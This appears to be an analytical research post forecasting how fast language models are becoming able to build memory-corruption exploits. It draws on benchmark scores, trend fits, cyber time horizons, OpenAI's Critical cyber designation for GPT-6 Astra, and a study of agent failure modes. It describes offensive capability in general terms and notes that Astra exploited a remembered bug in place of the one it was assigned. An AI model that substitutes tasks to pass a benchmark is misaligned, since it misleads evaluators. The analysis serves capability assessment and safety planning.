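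The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 varies considerably between tests. Opus 5 produced 59% as many Firefox exploits as Mythos 5, but 75% as many on ExploitBench. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both have two hours. The gap in OSS-Fuzz hijacks, four against 13, would arise by chance between 0.4% and 5% of the time, depending on how many targets both models hijacked.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* presents Opus 5's weaker exploitation as the intended result of keeping offensive cyber tasks out of its training. Anthropic's system card attributes the exploitation skill Opus 5 does have to general improvement, but does not say that the missing training caused the gap.

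The gap would show the effect of cyber training only if Mythos 5 had received such training and otherwise resembled Opus 5. Anthropic's statement in April was about Mythos Preview, so it doesn't establish how Mythos 5 was trained. Anthropic does judge Mythos 5 and Opus 5 comparable at AI research and development, and AISI found them about equally capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. These similarities would make a cause specific to exploitation more likely.

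Other evidence suggests a more general difference between the models. Mythos 5 also led Opus 5 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long cyber operations, by 47.0% to 33.7%. SecurityWeek describes Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the public version of the model behind Mythos 5. A lower price suggests a smaller model, though not reliably. Size could explain some of the gap even if the models had the same cyber training.

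The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative about Anthropic's April account. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet the model ran code in 99 ExploitBench attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.8. If that description is accurate, general improvement was enough to produce most of the ability that had seemed unique to Mythos Preview. A model can still learn about security from the public code, patches and write-ups in its training data.

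Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, about three months after Mozilla fixed the Firefox bugs in the benchmark, so it may include the fixes. The V8 bugs in ExploitBench were also public. Prior exposure is less of a concern with OSS-Fuzz because the model has to find a bug in fully patched code. On ten OSS-Fuzz targets, Opus 5 achieved either a complete hijack or the ability to write a chosen value at a chosen address, which are the two highest levels. Opus 4.8 reached neither level on any target. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 times.

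## Whether the trend supports forecasts of reliable primitive building

Forecasts that models would soon automate exploit development appeared before most of the scores that might support them. In January 2026, security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a group's ability to develop exploits would soon depend on how many tokens it could process rather than how many hackers it employed.

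Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different mitigations, constraints and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Both turned the bug into a way to read and change the program's memory at will, with no published exploit to copy. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. Most solves took less than an hour, but GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours for the hardest scenario.

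Heelan calls a task industrialised when tokens are the only limit on getting it done. This requires an agent that can search for solutions without human help and a fast, accurate way to check them. Exploit development suits both requirements, because a tester can run an exploit and see whether it did something the program forbids. As his tasks became harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more tokens, until his budget ran out.

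He cautioned that QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times simpler, and that the exploits relied on known gaps in the mitigations rather than new ways of breaking them. All the exploits started from the same bug, so they provide little evidence of how many other bugs the agents could have exploited.

Heelan expected models to solve the same problems in larger engines "either now or in the near future". Anthropic's models could not yet do this reliably when he wrote. Opus 4.6, which is newer than the model he used, rarely exploited Firefox and gained almost nothing from extra time on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview, announced less than three months after the essay, did benefit from more time, so using more tokens produces exploits only once a model is capable enough for the target.

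Anthropic's own assessment became outdated just as quickly. In early 2026, it judged that Opus 4.6, released in February, was far better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but it was true of the best models for two months at most, because Anthropic published Mythos Preview's exploitation scores on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview weeks before then, so outsiders were forecasting from older information than the developer had.

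In May, Wang and colleagues concluded from ExploitGym that frontier AI was "rapidly advancing toward fully automated exploit generation", but did not say when it would get there. They acknowledged that agents were not yet reliable across all targets and warned against treating that unreliability as lasting protection.

David Brumley, co-author of ExploitBench and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, is more cautious about his own results. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) that they concern one type of vulnerability in a very sophisticated target, and that a model might not do equally well against a web application. Bugcrowd also offers training environments meant to improve models at this work. If developers train on tasks like the benchmark's, scores on V8 could rise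 faster than skill on other software.

Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck told the magazine that he expected models to get 1% better every month or quarter and to become "really good" over two to four years. Progress on ExploitGym was already much faster. In OpenAI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, which was less than three and a half months older.

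### Three meanings of "reliable"

These forecasts are hard to compare because "reliable" can refer to per-attempt success (the chance that one try at a given bug works), coverage, or success with defences on. By the per-attempt standard, Mythos Preview was already reliable at one step, building a primitive inside V8's heap sandbox. On the V8 bugs where it ever did this, it succeeded in 94% of attempts.

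Coverage is the share of a class of bugs that a model can exploit at all. Mythos Preview built a primitive outside the sandbox on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, so its coverage at that stage was about half. Success can be much lower with defences on. GPT-5.5's ExploitGym count, for example, fell from 120 to 21 when they were enabled.

Heelan's forecast depends on coverage and on success with defences on, but it can hold even if per-attempt success is low. At $30 per run, a model that succeeds once in ten runs costs an average of $300 per exploit. Heelan distinguishes this offline search from work inside a live network, which requires high per-attempt success because one mistake can end the operation. He says his experiment provides less information about such work. He suggests watching whether companies can sell agents that fully automate running production systems, since those agents also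 have to avoid irreversible mistakes.

Fully automated exploit generation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, also depends mainly on coverage. For the exploits to work against current systems, it depends on success with defences enabled as well. Brumley's caution is about coverage, since he questions whether results for one class of target apply to another. Price was discussing reliable exploitation at scale, which needs all three, so his longer timescale doesn't directly contradict Heelan's.

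### A date from two ExploitGym scores

ExploitGym's scores make it tempting to calculate when models will become reliable. GPT-5.4, dated 5 March 2026, solved 54 of 898 tasks, and GPT-5.5, dated 23 April, solved 120. A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so a better choice is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the solve rate. In percentages, this line becomes an S-shaped curve that rises slowly near 0% and 100% and fastest at 50%.

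GPT-5.4's log-odds are ln(54/844) = −2.749, and GPT-5.5's are ln(120/778) = −1.869. The increase is 0.880 in 49 days, or about 0.018 per day. A solve rate of 90% has log-odds of ln(9) = 2.197, which is 4.066 above GPT-5.5's. At the same daily rate, a model would reach 90% 226 days after GPT-5.5, on 5 December 2026.

This assumes that all 898 bugs are exploitable. If only the 239 bugs solved in at least one run of the original study are exploitable, GPT-5.4 solved 23% of the exploitable bugs and GPT-5.5 solved 50%. The line is then steeper and reaches 90%, or 215 tasks, after 87 days, on 19 July.

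| Assumed number of exploitable bugs | Date for 90% of them | Predicted for 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 898 | 5 December 2026 | 63% of tasks | 42.4% of tasks |
| 239 | 19 July 2026 | 231 tasks | about 368 tasks |

The first line predicted scores that were too high. It gives 35% to 48% for July, depending on the day, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% in two hours. It gives 63% for the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.4% under more generous conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that test had a token limit but no time limit. It used an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, so the score amounts to about 368 solves. The new version also keeps the agent offline, which may make it somewhat harder, but probably not by enough to explain the 20-point gap.

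The second line's prediction of 215 solves by 19 July appears to have been about right, since Sol's two-hour score in July corresponds to about 224 of the original tasks. But the conclusion that models would by then exploit nearly every exploitable bug was wrong. Sol's six-hour score corresponds to about 303 tasks, so many more than 239 bugs were exploitable.

A line fits any two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show how far later scores may stray from the line. The forecast also depends heavily on release dates. If OpenAI had released the same GPT-5.5 two weeks later, the forecast date for reaching 90% would have moved by 11 weeks, to late February 2027.

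The choice of models matters even more. A trend drawn from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, about two months apart, would give a date in early July 2026. One drawn from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would give no date, because the score fell. The counts with defences on, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 21 for GPT-5.5, would put 90% in mid-September 2026, earlier than the forecast with defences off. This order makes no sense, because defended targets are harder for models to exploit. It results from the increase from 3 to 21 being very steep in log-odds, even though it is only 2% of the benchmark.

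Later scores help to estimate the slope, but the highest achievable score is still unknown. In OpenAI's July results, log-odds rose by 0.62 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and in its September results they rose by 0.53 from Sol to Astra. The combined rise of 1.15 took 133 days, about half the daily rate between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Continuing from Astra at this slower rate gives a score of 90% in June 2027. That date would also be meaningless if, for example, only 60% of the bugs are exploitable. Even a score of 90% would show only that a model can exploit most of these old bugs with the defences off.

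### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon avoids part of this problem because it has no fixed ceiling. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long human experts need for them. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI assigns a human completion time to each task in its narrow cyber suite. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across the suite to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

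AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeats that figure. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would multiply by 2.8 at the first rate and by almost six at the second.

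Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are a one-off departure from the old one, and its suite has few tasks long enough to help settle the question. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The earlier trend is more robust, since leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

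Two other studies found similar rates. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that used five benchmarks and found a doubling time of roughly five months. The best models then had a horizon of six minutes at a 50% success rate, with one attempt per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a later study by Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts. That study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate.

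Both studies' methods come from METR, which makes their agreement on doubling times less impressive. Their horizons are also inconsistent with each other. An increase from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours with models from February 2026 would mean a doubling time of under two months, about three times as fast as the trend in either study. Differences in tasks, budgets or human times must account for much of that increase, so a horizon from one study can't be the starting point for another study's trend.

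Time horizons are weak evidence of skill at memory corruption. AISI lists reverse engineering and web exploitation among the skills in its suite, but doesn't report what share of the tasks involve memory corruption or give a separate horizon for them. A model could therefore double its horizon without getting better at building heap primitives. AISI also estimates that METR's horizon for general software tasks has been doubling every 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure for cyber tasks. This suggests that cyber horizons may largely reflect a general ability to complete long tasks. That ability helps with exploitation, but the other skills exploitation requires may improve at a different rate.

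AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It adds that the evidence cannot show when models will reach a particular capability or how they will perform against defended real-world systems. A forecast of reliable primitive building would need both pieces of information.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI based its safety planning on an informal forecast of this kind. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it expected progress to continue and planned as though each new model could reach the High level of cyber capability. A High model can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

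In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its upcoming Astra model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
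- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The first condition is about coverage with defences on. It doesn't require a high success rate per attempt, because a model that needs many tries can still produce working exploits.

The most direct evidence comes from two tests, one on a browser and one on an operating-system kernel, both widely used and hardened. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper copies of the agent). Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and, after 29 hours, had an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran code. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted the exploit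 to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

These successes show that an agent working alone could exploit hardened software. The browser test is especially informative because the missing defences delayed Astra by hours but did not stop it. However, one browser and one operating system are a small sample for a definition that requires "many" systems. OpenAI withholds the product names for safety reasons. It also doesn't report how many attempts failed, so outsiders can't estimate a success rate.

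Astra's perfect ExploitBench score is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. OpenAI combined five attempts at each bug and gave full credit if any achieved code execution, so the score measures coverage and can't show per-attempt reliability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled another published V8 bug and exploited that one instead. OpenAI acknowledges that such knowledge may have inflated the score, and Astra did much worse on V8 bugs disclosed after its training data ended.

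OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software its internal systems use. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1% of the time or less. Astra succeeded on four of five runtimes, which execute other programs' code, but only five of 14 programs that read file formats.

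Irregular's outside tests are harder to reconcile with the designation. According to the system card, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Elite, the top difficulty group. Irregular's tests ran without public internet access, while OpenAI's expert-led tests allowed web access and ran for up to 41 hours. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened".

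FrontierCyber also covers more than memory corruption. In one case from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a flaw that let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. This is a failure to enforce permissions, and nothing in the description suggests a memory error.

Irregular's results also suggest less steady progress between models than OpenAI's benchmark scores do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that FrontierCyber success rates remained low and that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws Sol found, so the company concluded that Sol had not crossed a new threshold. Astra then solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. A forecaster looking only at GPT-5.5 and Sol would probably have expected a smaller gain.

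### Agents that skip stages

The clearest study of failure in binary exploitation tested models from before this jump. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE security symposium, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama gave 28 pwn challenges to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex. The challenges came from contests held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts. Unlike the larger benchmarks, the study reports heap exploitation separately.

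| Type of challenge | Number | Solved by Opus 4.6 | Solved by GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, heap exploitation | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary programs, other | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 28 | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

Among the challenges in ordinary programs, both agents did much worse on those involving the heap. If heap challenges were no harder than the others, results this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for Opus 4.6 and about 2% for GPT-5.3. The groups are small, but the results support the common view that the heap is especially difficult for models.

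Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 rarely failed to find the bug. Opus 4.6 found it in 27 challenges, but obtained a needed memory address hidden by address randomization in only 15 and built a primitive in 12. GPT-5.3 found the bug in 26 challenges, but obtained a needed address in only 18 and built a primitive in 19.

Two human experts read the logs of the failed runs and found two common patterns. In one, the agent tried to go straight from the bug to the final goal. In a QuickJS challenge, for example, GPT-5.3 gained control of which instruction would run next before it had learned any valid address to use. The program crashed, and the agent had to redesign the exploit but ran out of time. In the other, triggering a heap bug also damaged the program's record of free memory, so later steps failed. The agent kept retrying them without recognising the cause.

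These failures don't necessarily contradict Heelan's results, in which the older GPT-5.2 succeeded on QuickJS with address randomization and several other defences on. The bugs were different, and Heelan allowed far more work, with ten runs per agent and over three hours for the hardest task. His forecast assumes that an attacker can pay for many attempts, so it is compatible with a low success rate per attempt on a small budget.

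When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit to two hours on the unsolved challenges, Opus 4.6's total rose from 11 to 16 and GPT-5.3's from 16 to 23. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra time, because they reran only the failures and the totals could not fall. They conclude that address randomization remains an effective barrier even with more time. That is true of the hardest heap and kernel challenges, which stayed unsolved, but GPT-5.3 solved 82% of the set after the extension.

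Newer models fail in similar ways. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 struggled to turn plans into working exploits in POMA, and GPT-5.6 recovered most of the bugs in CyberBinGym but exploited only a fifth of the programs. Building working exploits has therefore remained difficult through several generations of models, although they have overcome particular barriers. In its account of ExploitBench, Anthropic called escape from V8's heap sandbox the next "capability cliff", but by September Astra could run code in every ExploitBench task.

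Some of the failures may be fixable without a better model. Fujiwara and colleagues gave agents logs of their own failed attempts on eight of the hardest challenges. Success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five challenges they had previously failed to solve. A forecast that treats the original 2% as the models' limit would underestimate them, although 26% is still far from reliable for an attacker who gets only one try.
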